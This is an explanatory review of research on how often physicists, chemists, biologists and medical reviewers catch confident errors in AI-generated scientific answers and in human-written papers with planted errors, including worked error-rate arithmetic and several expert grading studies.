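# How well domain experts detect confident errors in AI-generated scientific answers

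## What is a confident error, and what does it take to catch one?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary prose. Scientists ask these models questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and usually get a complete answer, with a derivation or mechanism leading to a stated result. Some of those results are wrong. When nobody has worked out the right result beforehand, the main safeguard is often an expert who reads the answer critically. Researchers can measure how often experts notice the errors, but they have done so with natural scientists less than one might expect, and much of the evidence comes from medicine, programming and peer review of journal papers.

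A confident error is a wrong answer that shows no sign of doubt and comes with a plausible explanation. The term excludes wrong answers that open by admitting uncertainty and wrong numbers given without any explanation. "Confident" describes only the wording of the answer, not the inner workings of the model. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related term, "scientific confabulation", for fluent and plausible text that is factually wrong. One of its examples is the claim that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration. Mitochondria do carry out respiration, but the process breaks glucose down.

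The reader who has to notice a confident error is a domain expert, meaning someone with doctoral-level training or equivalent practice in the question's field. Fields are broad, so a reviewer's specialty can still be far from the question. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) reports scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the right field score 65–74%, while people with doctorates in other fields score around 34% with free use of the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

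### An example from acoustics

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, recorded a real case. An aeroacoustics researcher (aeroacoustics is the study of the sound that moving air makes) wrote questions about his own papers and read the answers of a system running on Mixtral, an open model that is small by current standards. One question concerned "BVI noise". The initials stand for blade-vortex interaction: a rotor blade runs into the swirl of air that an earlier blade left behind, the force on the blade changes abruptly, and the blade radiates a sharp slapping sound. In outline, the answer went like this:

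1. BVI stands for "Boundary Value Problem". **(The false step.)**
2. The physics of BVI noise involves monopole terms. (Also false, and in keeping with step 1.)

A monopole source behaves like a small sphere that swells and shrinks, pushing air out equally in all directions. A dipole source comes from a fluctuating force on the air. Blade-vortex interaction is a dipole source, so the answer was wrong about the physics as well as the name.

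The error reads as true because its parts are all real. Acousticians routinely solve boundary value problems, and monopole terms appear alongside dipole terms in the theory of rotor noise. A reader who checks only whether the second statement fits the first will find nothing wrong. The only visible clue is that the initials don't match, since a boundary value problem would be abbreviated BVP. The researcher didn't need that clue, having written the paper in question, and was as close to the subject as a reviewer can be.

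An error can come after correct steps. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on recent science-olympiad problems, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used the correct theory in a physics answer but took its value from the wrong point on the correct curve. On a chemistry problem from the same test, runs of Google's Gemini described a believable reaction pathway but didn't give the right intermediate structures, and scored zero out of six. A reviewer who checked only the theory would pass the first answer. To fail the second, the reviewer has to check each structure.

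Confident errors may become harder to catch as models improve and the rest of the answer gets better. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which presents a set of research-level physics problems, includes a specialist's comments on answers to a problem in quantum error correction, the protection of quantum computers against noise. On one part of the problem, the weakest models gave confusing solutions that changed between attempts, so nobody would have trusted them. The best models' wrong answers were well formatted and plausible, with errors in the algebra or the assumptions, and the specialist considered those models more dangerous. On the hardest part, none of the models that failed admitted that they could not solve the problem, though the specialist thought a researcher would easily see through the results. These are one person's impressions of 2025 models on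 one problem.

### Answering, judging, and spotting a machine

Experiments with experts and AI answers measure several different skills, and people can easily quote a result about one as if it were about another.

An examination tests whether people can answer questions. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry test, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions before seeing the source evidence. On 94.0% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the labelled answer. This is good evidence that these chemists know their chemistry, but it doesn't show how many of them would have rejected a wrong answer presented with a persuasive mechanism.

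Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. A physicist can reject a formula because its units are wrong, or because it gives nonsense when a mass goes to zero, without being able to derive the right one. Judging can also be harder, because reviewers tend to follow the answer's reasoning and may then have to discard a wrong idea it gave them, a problem they wouldn't have if they worked from scratch.

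Telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text is also a separate skill. A reader might recognise machine prose every time without knowing whether the chemistry in it is right. Catching confident errors requires judging whether an answer is correct, so results on the other two skills are only indirect evidence of how well experts do it.

Even among judging tasks, the instruction changes what the reader has to do. Abram, who writes about tests for machines, points out that a reader told "this paper contains an error, find it" knows there is an error to find, while a reader told "review this paper for correctness" must also decide whether to object at all. He considers the second task far more realistic and far harder, and there is no obvious reason why people should differ from machines here. A study that tells its experts an error is present will probably overestimate how well they catch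 errors in practice.

### Four outcomes of a review

Suppose a chemist reviews 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and either approves or rejects each one. The chemist rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | error caught: 120 | error missed: 80 |
| Answer is correct | correct answer rejected: 80 | correct answer passed: 720 |

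The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer marks as wrong, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the reviewer marks as wrong, here 80 out of 800, or 10%.

A detection rate means little on its own, because anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. Even in less extreme cases, a higher detection rate can leave a larger share of errors among the approved answers. Suppose a second chemist rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones. This chemist has a higher detection rate than the first, but 11% of the answers they approve are wrong, compared with 10% for the first. They let only 40 errors through, but they also reject 480 correct answers and approve only 320.

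### How many errors survive

For anyone who has to use the approved answers, the number to know is the surviving error share, the share of approved answers that are in fact wrong. It depends on the share of wrong answers before review (p), the detection rate (s) and the false alarm rate (f). The reviewer approves a fraction 1−s of the wrong answers, which make up p of the total, and a fraction 1−f of the correct ones, which make up 1−p. Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives

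surviving error share = p(1−s) / [p(1−s) + (1−p)(1−f)]

With the first chemist's numbers, p = 0.20, s = 0.60 and f = 0.10, the numerator is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 and the denominator is 0.08 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.80. The surviving error share is 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. The review halves the share of wrong answers from 20%, which is probably a smaller reduction than most people would expect from a reviewer who catches most errors and rarely rejects correct answers.

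A p of 0.20 is realistic for hard questions. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists repair or discard the faulty questions in several physics tests. On the cleaned-up physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7%, so about 21% of its answers were wrong. Routine questions should give a lower p.

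If s equals f, the surviving error share is exactly p, so a reviewer who rejects wrong and correct answers at the same rate does not lower the error rate, however many errors they reject. When p is small, most rejections can be mistakes. With p = 0.05 and the first chemist's rates, 1,000 answers contain 50 wrong ones, and the chemist rejects 30 of these along with 95 correct answers. Only 2.3% of the approved answers are wrong, but 76% of the rejected answers are correct.

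Real rates can be much worse than the chemist's. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinician who reviewed 222 answers from a version of GPT-4 to medical examination questions. The team had picked the questions mainly because the model failed them, so 160 of the answers were wrong. The clinician's detection rate was 44% and the false alarm rate 8%. With p = 0.72, the formula gives a surviving error share of 61%, so most of the answers the clinician approved were wrong. With p = 0.20, the same rates would give 13%. This was a general clinician facing unusually tricky questions from across medicine, so 44% is not a good estimate for a chemist reading about her own reaction. The example does show how much the value of an approval depends on the share of wrong answers in the set being reviewed.

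### Knowing which answers are wrong

Computing any of these rates requires knowing which answers are wrong. One way to know is to use an answer key, the set of answers that a test treats as correct, which experts usually write and check. But keys contain mistakes, as Ansari and colleagues found, and a reviewer who correctly disagrees with the key then looks wrong.

The other approach is to plant errors, so that researchers know what a reviewer should find. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues produced a flawed solution to each of 191 GPQA questions, arguing for a wrong choice. A language model wrote the first drafts. Twenty specialists, 17 of whom had a doctorate in a relevant field, then reworked most of the drafts so that the errors would fool a non-expert with time to search the web. Every solution had to contain a clear first error at a numbered step.

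Planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make unprompted, and the text they are planted in may already contain a real error. A reviewer who finds the real error gets no credit or is even marked as raising a false alarm. Abram proposes that testers separate four cases: the reviewer finds the planted error, finds a real one, objects to a correct step, or misses the planted error. Only the last two are failures. Automatic scoring cannot reliably tell a real find from a baseless objection, so someone has to read the objections.

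### Rejecting a wrong answer for a wrong reason

Suppose a reviewer rejects the answer about BVI noise because he believes that monopole terms never occur in rotor noise. He is right to reject it, but his reason is false, since a blade also makes monopole noise by pushing air aside as it passes. The usual scoring counts this as a caught error, even though he didn't notice that the answer expanded "BVI" incorrectly. He will also reject the next correct answer he sees about monopole noise.

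Reviewers can reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason, and *FindTheFlaws* gives some idea of how often. Recchia and colleagues scored whether a reviewer's verdict was correct separately from whether the reviewer named the actual fault. Programmers read explanations of whether a piece of code solved a given problem. They marked 92% of the 633 faulty explanations as faulty, but named a fault that matched the reference description in only 60%. On those figures, about a third of the rejections rested on something else. The real proportion is likely lower, because a language model decided which descriptions matched, and two competent people can describe the same fault quite differently. Still, a detection rate that counts only verdicts is best read as an upper limit on how often reviewers understood what was wrong.

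Rejecting a wrong answer for a mistaken reason matters little if the answer is then discarded. But if someone uses the objection to correct the answer, they may change a sound step and leave the false one in place.

### Two biases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms from settings such as aviation: people overlook a problem because the automated system failed to flag it, and they act on the system's wrong advice. A scientist can do both with a single answer, by overlooking a condition it left out and by accepting its wrong result. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), summarising earlier research, links the bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own check when they already have a lot to keep in mind, as they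 often do when reading a long derivation.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A chemist who expects a reaction to run by a certain mechanism will judge an answer more favourably if it proposes that mechanism. The belief can also be about the model itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a model is very competent because they are being paid to evaluate it. A judge who assumes this will view each of the model's answers more favourably.

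When a model's answer contradicts an expert's long-held belief, automation bias makes the expert more likely to accept the answer, while confirmation bias makes them more likely to reject it, whether or not it is correct. Confirmation bias can therefore lead experts to reject correct answers as well as miss errors.

The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* offers weak evidence that prior belief affects reviewers' judgments. After 149 questions, Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who worked through the whole set, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who had shared the set between them, showed no change. The later questions were different, so the warning may not be the whole explanation. If it is, a reviewer's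 s and f vary with what the reviewer has heard about p.

### Where people rely on expert review

Test-makers rely on expert judgment to grade AI answers and to write the answer keys. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields and decided whether the model, the automatic grader or the question was at fault. Missing an error inflates a model's score, and marking a correct answer wrong lowers it.

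Developers use people's verdicts on a model's answers as feedback in training. When a reviewer approves a confident error, the model is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to produce similar ones. This problem gets worse when the model can draw on knowledge the reviewer lacks, which is the concern of a field called scalable oversight.

Journals rely on expert referees to review manuscripts, a practice much older than language models. Researchers have tested this practice with planted errors. Referees can miss a mistake whether a person or a model made it, and other scientists may then build on the error.

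Daily research is the least visible case. The scientists who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked about their own papers and were deliberately looking for errors. A scientist who asks a model about an unfamiliar method during daily research has no answer key, usually has no second reader, and does not know p.

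## How many planted errors do experts find in scientific texts written by people?

Experts miss errors in texts written by people too, so persuasive prose may not be the reason a specialist misses an error in an AI answer. Nobody can tell whether AI answers are unusually hard to check without knowing how much experts miss in human-written texts. Some of the best evidence comes from medical journals, which have sent their reviewers manuscripts with planted errors and counted how many the reviews mentioned.

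### Nine major errors in a medical paper

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial with about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The team took three published papers, each reporting a randomised controlled trial (an experiment that assigns participants to treatments by chance). They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors. The papers covered topics such as medical records and communication, so that reviewers from any branch of medicine could judge them. Reviewers had three weeks for each paper, were unpaid, and knew the papers were part of a study.

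Peer reviewers missed most of the planted errors in a trial reanalysed by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, although two of the three groups of reviewers had received training by then.

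Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, which means assigning participants in a way that can make the groups differ from the start. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were more likely to miss errors about the study's context. One plausible reason is that biased randomisation breaks a rule that medical researchers learn early and can be seen in a single passage, while noticing a problem with context may require knowledge from outside the paper.

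Reviewers also varied widely around the average. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing that discusses the trial, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4, so some reviewers must have been more skilled or more persistent than others. Editors seem partly able to identify the better reviewers. Callaham found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers did. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of their ability to find flaws.

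### Could the experiment itself explain the misses?

Schroter and colleagues list several reasons their figures might be misleading. Reviewers may have tried less hard because the exercise was artificial, or harder because they knew someone was scoring them. Some looked the papers up, recognised them as altered versions of published articles and searched more carefully. Others may have stopped once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting the paper, in which case 29% underestimates the share they could have found.

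In an earlier experiment, from 1998, researchers sent reviewers a paper with eight weaknesses, and the 221 who replied commented on two of them on average. One group did not know it was in a study. The groups did not differ significantly, so knowing about the experiment probably doesn't explain much of the poor performance. Hiding the authors' identities and asking reviewers to sign their reports made no clear difference either.

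The number of errors reviewers find can depend on the result a paper reports. In one experiment, reviewers received one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript. The methods sections were identical, but one version reported a positive result and the other reported no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and gave the methods section of the positive version higher scores. This looks like confirmation bias, in which people check a paper's methods less carefully when they like its conclusion.

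### Missing most errors but rejecting the paper

The 29% is the share of errors that reviewers found, whereas the detection rate for AI answers depends on whether a reviewer approves or rejects the whole answer. After the team's changes, the BMJ papers were so poor that Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation. Among the reviewers who went on to review a second paper, 70% recommended rejecting the first, even though they missed most of its major errors, finding an average of only 2.67.

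Reviewers could miss most of the errors in a paper and still find at least one, because each paper contained nine. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing all nine is 0.71⁹, or about 5%, so the reviewer finds at least one 95% of the time. The same reviewer would find the error in a text with only one error just 29% of the time. The real chance of finding at least one of nine must be lower than 95%, because reviewers differ and a careless one tends to miss everything.

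An AI answer may well have just one error that matters, such as a value read from the wrong point on the correct curve. If reviewers found that error no more often than the BMJ's reviewers found a typical planted one, they would approve most wrong answers. The 70% rejection rate therefore overstates how often reviewers would reject AI answers with one error.

### Training

The BMJ trial mainly tested whether training helps reviewers. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received the same material to study alone, and a control group received no training. Reviewers read the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

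| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error than the control group. On the third paper the difference was smaller, and no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well reviewers had done at the start. Just after training, reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

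Training had a larger effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group, and on the third the figures were 91% and 74%. The trained reviewers may have become better at telling bad papers from good ones, or they may have become harsher on all papers. The trial can't show which, because every paper in it was bad, so we don't know how often these reviewers would have rejected a good one.

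Later evidence is broadly consistent with this. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, found 10 studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. In two of the studies, emails reminding reviewers to check items on reporting checklists probably made little or no difference to how complete the reporting was. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research linking extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviewing, though people who choose such training may differ in other ways.

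### BrainBench: choosing the real result

The medical experiments concern flaws in how a study was done. BrainBench, a neuroscience test, uses false statements about nature, which are closer to the errors in AI answers. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" and then revise every later sentence that would have revealed the original result. Participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought was real.

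The 171 participants were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 66.2%, among answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the item. Undergraduates, other predoctoral students and doctoral students made 404 of the 1,011 judgments, so not all participants were domain experts in the sense used here. Self-rated expertise is also a crude measure of how closely someone's specialty matches an abstract's topic.

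Confidence was more informative, since participants who felt surer of a choice were more likely to be right. An expert's stated confidence may therefore help separate strong approvals from weak ones, at least when the text contains no argument defending the false result.

The language models did much better, averaging 81.4%. They did not write an answer or explain a choice. Luo and colleagues computed how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called perplexity:

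perplexity = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) ]

Here t is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the abstract, and p is the probability that the model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Text that the model predicts well has a low perplexity, so the team counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The team tested fifteen models, including some that were small for the time, and all of them scored above the human average.

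The models' advantage over people depended on context. When the models saw only the sentences with the altered results, they did much worse, so the background and methods must contain clues about which result is real. The human participants had the same clues but evidently made less use of them. People and models also mostly found different items hard. The correlation in item difficulty between people and models was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

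The models' higher scores don't mean that they understood the experiments better than the neuroscientists did. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also do very well on BrainBench, which suggests that a model can score well by learning statistical patterns in the literature, without reading anything like a scientist. The neuroscientists' score of 63.4% matters more for human reviewers because it shows how little a false result stands out, even to people in the field, when the rest of the text agrees with it.

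Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 abstracts that GPT-4 had altered and found a similar pattern. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a follow-up on combining human and machine judgments, reports that the models were still clearly ahead on these abstracts, but by a smaller margin. Both sets of abstracts come from neuroscience. Luo and colleagues think the method would work in other fields that depend on recognising patterns, but less well in mathematics, where results follow by deduction.

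### From pairs of abstracts to single answers

A scientist reading an AI answer normally has no correct version to compare it with, and judging one version alone is harder than choosing between two. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, gives a rough conversion between the two tasks. It assumes that a reader's impression of each abstract's plausibility includes some random noise, and that a reader who sees a pair picks the one that seems more plausible. Let d be the average difference in plausibility between real and altered abstracts, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The accuracy on pairs is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 63.4% gives a d of about 0.48.

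A reader with this d who sees one abstract at a time, and sets the bar for rejection halfway between the two averages, would reject Φ(d/2), or about 60%, of the altered abstracts and about 40% of the real ones. If the reader instead kept the false alarm rate to 10%, like the first chemist in the earlier example, they would detect only about 21% of the altered abstracts, compared with the chemist's 60%. If 20% of the abstracts were altered, this reader's surviving error share would be about 18%, so the review would barely have reduced the share of errors.

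These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and they describe a task in which checking is nearly impossible. Participants in BrainBench had to predict how an experiment came out, and careful reading often could not settle it. The "correct" version is also only the published result, and some of those results may be wrong. A physicist reading a derivation can recompute a step or test a limiting case, and should do considerably better.

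### What carries over to AI answers

Some differences suggest that experts should catch more errors in AI answers than in manuscripts. A reviewer has to pay attention across many pages, while most AI answers take a few minutes to read. The BMJ's reviewers also worked unpaid on papers they would never use, whereas a chemist about to spend a week on a synthesis has a much better reason to check the route an AI suggested.

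Detection also depends on the kind of error. Many of the BMJ's planted errors were faults of method, which a reviewer can find by checking the paper against a list of good practices. No such list exists for a false reaction mechanism or a wrong boundary condition, so the reader has to recognise the error from knowledge of the subject or find it by working through the problem again.

Planted errors also vary in how well they fit the surrounding text. Abram warns that a reader can catch a crude error, such as a randomly flipped sign, by checking the algebra without understanding the physics. He recommends errors that keep the algebra consistent but make the physics wrong, such as applying a formula where it doesn't hold. BrainBench's writers did much the same by adjusting every sentence that conflicted with the new result. Confident errors from a language model often fit the surrounding text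 too, because the model writes the explanation to go with the result.

Because of these many differences, neither the 29% figure nor any other detection rate from these experiments should be used to predict what share of errors experts will find in AI answers. The experiments are more useful to help interpret later results. If chemists miss half the errors in a set of AI answers, this alone doesn't show that the AI's style misled them, since BMJ reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in papers written by people. To show that the style was responsible, a study would have to put the same errors into human-written and AI-written texts and give both to similar experts.

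## What do physicists, chemists and biologists catch when they grade AI answers in their own fields?

Several research teams have asked working scientists to grade AI answers in their own fields. The scientists found many problems, including misreadings, missing evidence, outdated claims and references with invented details. We don't know how many errors they missed, because the teams did not plant errors in the answers, and where they had reference answers for comparison, the graders had often helped write them. No large controlled experiment appears to have measured how often natural scientists detect errors in AI answers within their own specialty.

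### Asking scientists about their own papers

The most detailed record of what experts notice comes from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, whose work also supplied the earlier rotor noise example. Their system used retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that it searched a set of papers for sentences related to a question, then passed them to a language model, which wrote an answer with citations. Two senior researchers on the team asked it 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on every answer. One worked in aeroacoustics and the other in non-destructive evaluation, the search for flaws in a material without damaging it.

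The team used these comments to draw up a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (invented content), incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine several papers, formatting problems and system failures. A model developer labelled the same 68 answers. Of the 49 labels from this first pass, the developer and the experts had 20 in common, while 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. For one answer about testing a microphone array, the developer noted that crucial information was missing. The researcher specified that the answer had left out the main test, from which the array team had learned most of what it knew about improving the array.

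Ten other researchers, all recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center, then tested the schema. They had 10 to 45 years of experience in fields ranging from aeroacoustics and materials science to computer engineering and safety-critical systems, so the results describe engineers at least as much as physicists. Each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time, thinking aloud and commenting on whatever they noticed, and then worked through a checklist of 34 questions based on the schema.

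| Kind of error | Experts (of 10) who noticed it unprompted | Experts who noticed it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicts itself | 5 | 0 |
| Ignores a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invents page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
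| Invents all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The last column seems to count only errors the expert had not already noticed, since it shows zero for misinterpretations, which all ten experts had caught by then.

The experts were good at noticing, unprompted, when an answer got their work wrong. One asked what a diffractive optic is, and the answer said that it changes light through reflection, refraction and absorption, among other processes. These processes are real, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction, and the expert objected at once. The same expert asked how to make diffractive optics and got a description of their properties and uses. The expert found most of it true, but it didn't answer the question. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence is correct could easily approve such an answer.

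Another expert asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation". The system only acts in a crash, which is not nominal operation, so the model should have pointed out the contradiction. It didn't, and the expert put this down to missing background knowledge.

These experts had written both the papers and the questions, so they knew the material far better than most users would. One of the ten worried that a user who doesn't know the paper cannot tell when an answer leaves out an important section. In one case, the model answered that a paper gave no specific numerical results, but they were in a table on page 8. The expert who wrote the paper knew about the table, but another reader might have credited the model with honesty, as several of the experts did when it said that it couldn't answer.

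### The citations that most experts didn't check

Only one of the ten experts set out to check the citations without prompting. Others noticed false citations only by chance, as when one expert spotted mistakes in their own name. Once the checklist directed them to the citations, eight experts reported invented details, according to Martin-Boyle and colleagues' table, although they name only five in the text.

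This is the closest the session comes to measuring what experts miss. If the table is right, at least nine experts received answers containing invented citations, and one of those nine noticed them without help. If the text is right, it was one of six. Both figures are shares of experts rather than of errors, and the team doesn't report how many false citations the answers contained.

The team suggests that the experts did not know that language models often invent citations, and that checking citations is laborious in a short session. Another, simpler reason may be that a physicist can often tell that a mechanism is wrong by thinking about it, but has to look up a journal name or page number to find out that it is wrong. Many of the false citations in the first 68 answers were also mostly correct, with a real paper attached to the wrong journal or co-authors, so they looked familiar to someone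 who knew the literature.

Careful readers use references to check statements they are unsure about, so a false reference can be a serious fault even when the statement it accompanies is true. A reader who sees a full list of references may also feel less need to check anything.

The experiment can't show whether the checklist caused the improvement or a second reading would have been enough, because no comparison group reread the answers without the checklist. The pattern across kinds of error favours the checklist, at least for citations. A second reading alone could explain the few new finds for most kinds of error, but probably not the jump for citations. The checklist also covered invented numbers and invented terms, each of which only one expert had noticed unprompted, but nobody found a new case of either. The answers may have contained other invented numbers that the experts couldn't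 recognise even when they were looking for them.

Going through 34 questions tired the experts. Citation errors showed by far the largest gain of any single kind of error, so a much shorter list aimed at what experts tend to skip might keep much of the benefit. The team didn't test one. The answers came from a small model, and newer systems may invent fewer citations, which would give readers even less reason to check them.

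### Errors in answers about superconductors

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, physicists who specialise in high-temperature superconductors graded AI answers in their field. These materials carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that are very cold, but high for superconductors. The best-known family, the cuprates, contains copper and oxygen, and physicists still disagree about why cuprates superconduct. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions about them. Some had a definite numerical answer, and others asked for the evidence on a disputed theory.

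Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini were general products that could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the team had built, drew on 1,726 experimental papers that the team had collected. Nine specialists each graded the written answers to a subset of the questions, without knowing which system had produced them. They gave separate scores of 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) for balance between competing views, factual completeness, brevity and support from evidence. Two experts also graded the images that two of the systems supplied.

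NotebookLM scored significantly higher than each of the other five systems on completeness, evidence and balance. The differences were clearest for balance, where every p-value was about 0.0001 or lower, and least clear in the comparisons with Perplexity on evidence (p = 0.036) and with Gemini on completeness (p = 0.033). Access to good papers doesn't fully explain the result, because the team's own system used the same papers and did not differ significantly from any of the four web-based products on completeness. The team had also told NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, which was one of the things the graders marked.

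The grading scheme had no separate mark for correctness. A specialist might lower the mark for evidence or completeness because of a false statement, or mention it in a comment, but an answer with a mistake could still score highly if it was balanced, complete, brief and well referenced. The comments are therefore better evidence of which errors the physicists caught than the scores are.

One example that Guo and colleagues annotate is NotebookLM's answer to a question about pairing symmetry. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and the symmetry describes how the quantum state of a pair varies with direction. In the simplest case, called s-wave, it is the same in every direction. In the d-wave case it changes sign when you turn by 90 degrees. The answer concluded that the evidence strongly supports d-wave pairing in cuprates, which is the accepted view. The errors were further up, in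 a part that summarised the case for s-wave:

1. The answer said that neutron scattering and specific heat measurements had pointed to a state that is the same in every direction in one cuprate. The experts marked the neutron part as false, because neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry and none of the listed references mention it.
2. It cited early evidence for s-wave pairing in cuprates with added electrons, without saying that later work had overturned it. The later work was among the papers that the team had supplied.
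3. Two of its references had nothing to do with cuprates.

Anyone who opened the references could find the irrelevant ones. A reader would notice the outdated claim only if they knew how the debate continued after the cited papers came out. The claim about neutrons is even harder to catch, because neutron scattering is a standard technique for studying cuprates and the sentence would be unremarkable in an answer about their magnetism. A student who only wanted to know the accepted symmetry would have got the right one and had no reason to recheck the answer.

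The specialists also noticed omissions. One question asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of phase at absolute zero that could explain some of their strange behaviour at higher temperatures. The panel had written down ten lines of evidence that it expected a full answer to mention, and the best answers covered only a few of them. The systems seem to have missed some relevant papers in the collection because those papers did not use the words "quantum critical point". The panel's list served as a partial answer key for finding omissions, but nobody could write a similar list for false statements, because they can't predict everything that a model might get wrong.

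Venugopalan and Kim (2026), two members of the team, report in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* that the systems that relied on the open web also tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. A specialist is well placed to notice this kind of error, but others may miss it because each statement may accurately report what somebody once proposed.

### Wrong physics with the right number

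In another group's test, physicists gave zero marks to an answer containing a formula that passes a numerical check. The formula was for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and is roughly 1/137. Physicists can measure the constant very precisely, but no accepted theory predicts its value. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) ran the test for *Large language models eroding science understanding*, to show how easily someone could make a chatbot present fringe physics as established fact. They set up two versions of ChatGPT, one for the fine-structure constant and one for gravitational waves. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online repository for "alternative" science, and told it to treat them as authoritative.

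Two physics professors on the team, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, then graded the answers to eleven questions for correctness, giving each answer a mark out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.1, scored between 6 and 10, averaging 7.9. The fringe version never scored more than 2 for an answer about gravitational waves, and most of its answers about the fine-structure constant got zero from both physicists.

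One of the answers with two zeros included this formula for the inverse of the constant:

1/α = (2 × 3 × 11 × 41 / 43) × ln 2 × π

The right-hand side comes to 137.035999, which matches the measured value to nine figures, so a reader who checked the formula with a calculator would find no fault. But someone who is free to combine whole numbers with π and ln 2 can get close to almost any value by trying enough combinations, so the agreement is not evidence of a physical law. The physicists objected to the formula's meaning, and their own answer to whether such an expression exists was no, or not currently.

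The physicists, ordinary ChatGPT and the fringe version all answered that gravitational waves exist and that LIGO, a large American observatory, has detected them. But the fringe version described the waves as oscillations of a field or of the vacuum rather than distortions of spacetime. A grader who compared only the "yes" at the start of each answer would have marked the fringe version correct.

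This doesn't test detection very well, because the two physicists had selected the fringe papers and written the questions, and Collins and colleagues describe no step that hid which version had produced an answer. The marks show how wrong two specialists considered the answers to be, but not whether they would have caught one that appeared unannounced among ordinary answers, though they very probably would have with claims this far from accepted physics.

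The paper also argues that non-specialists would find the fringe answers convincing. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it on outside readers. The paper's evidence is that its non-physicist authors could not have told the difference without help.

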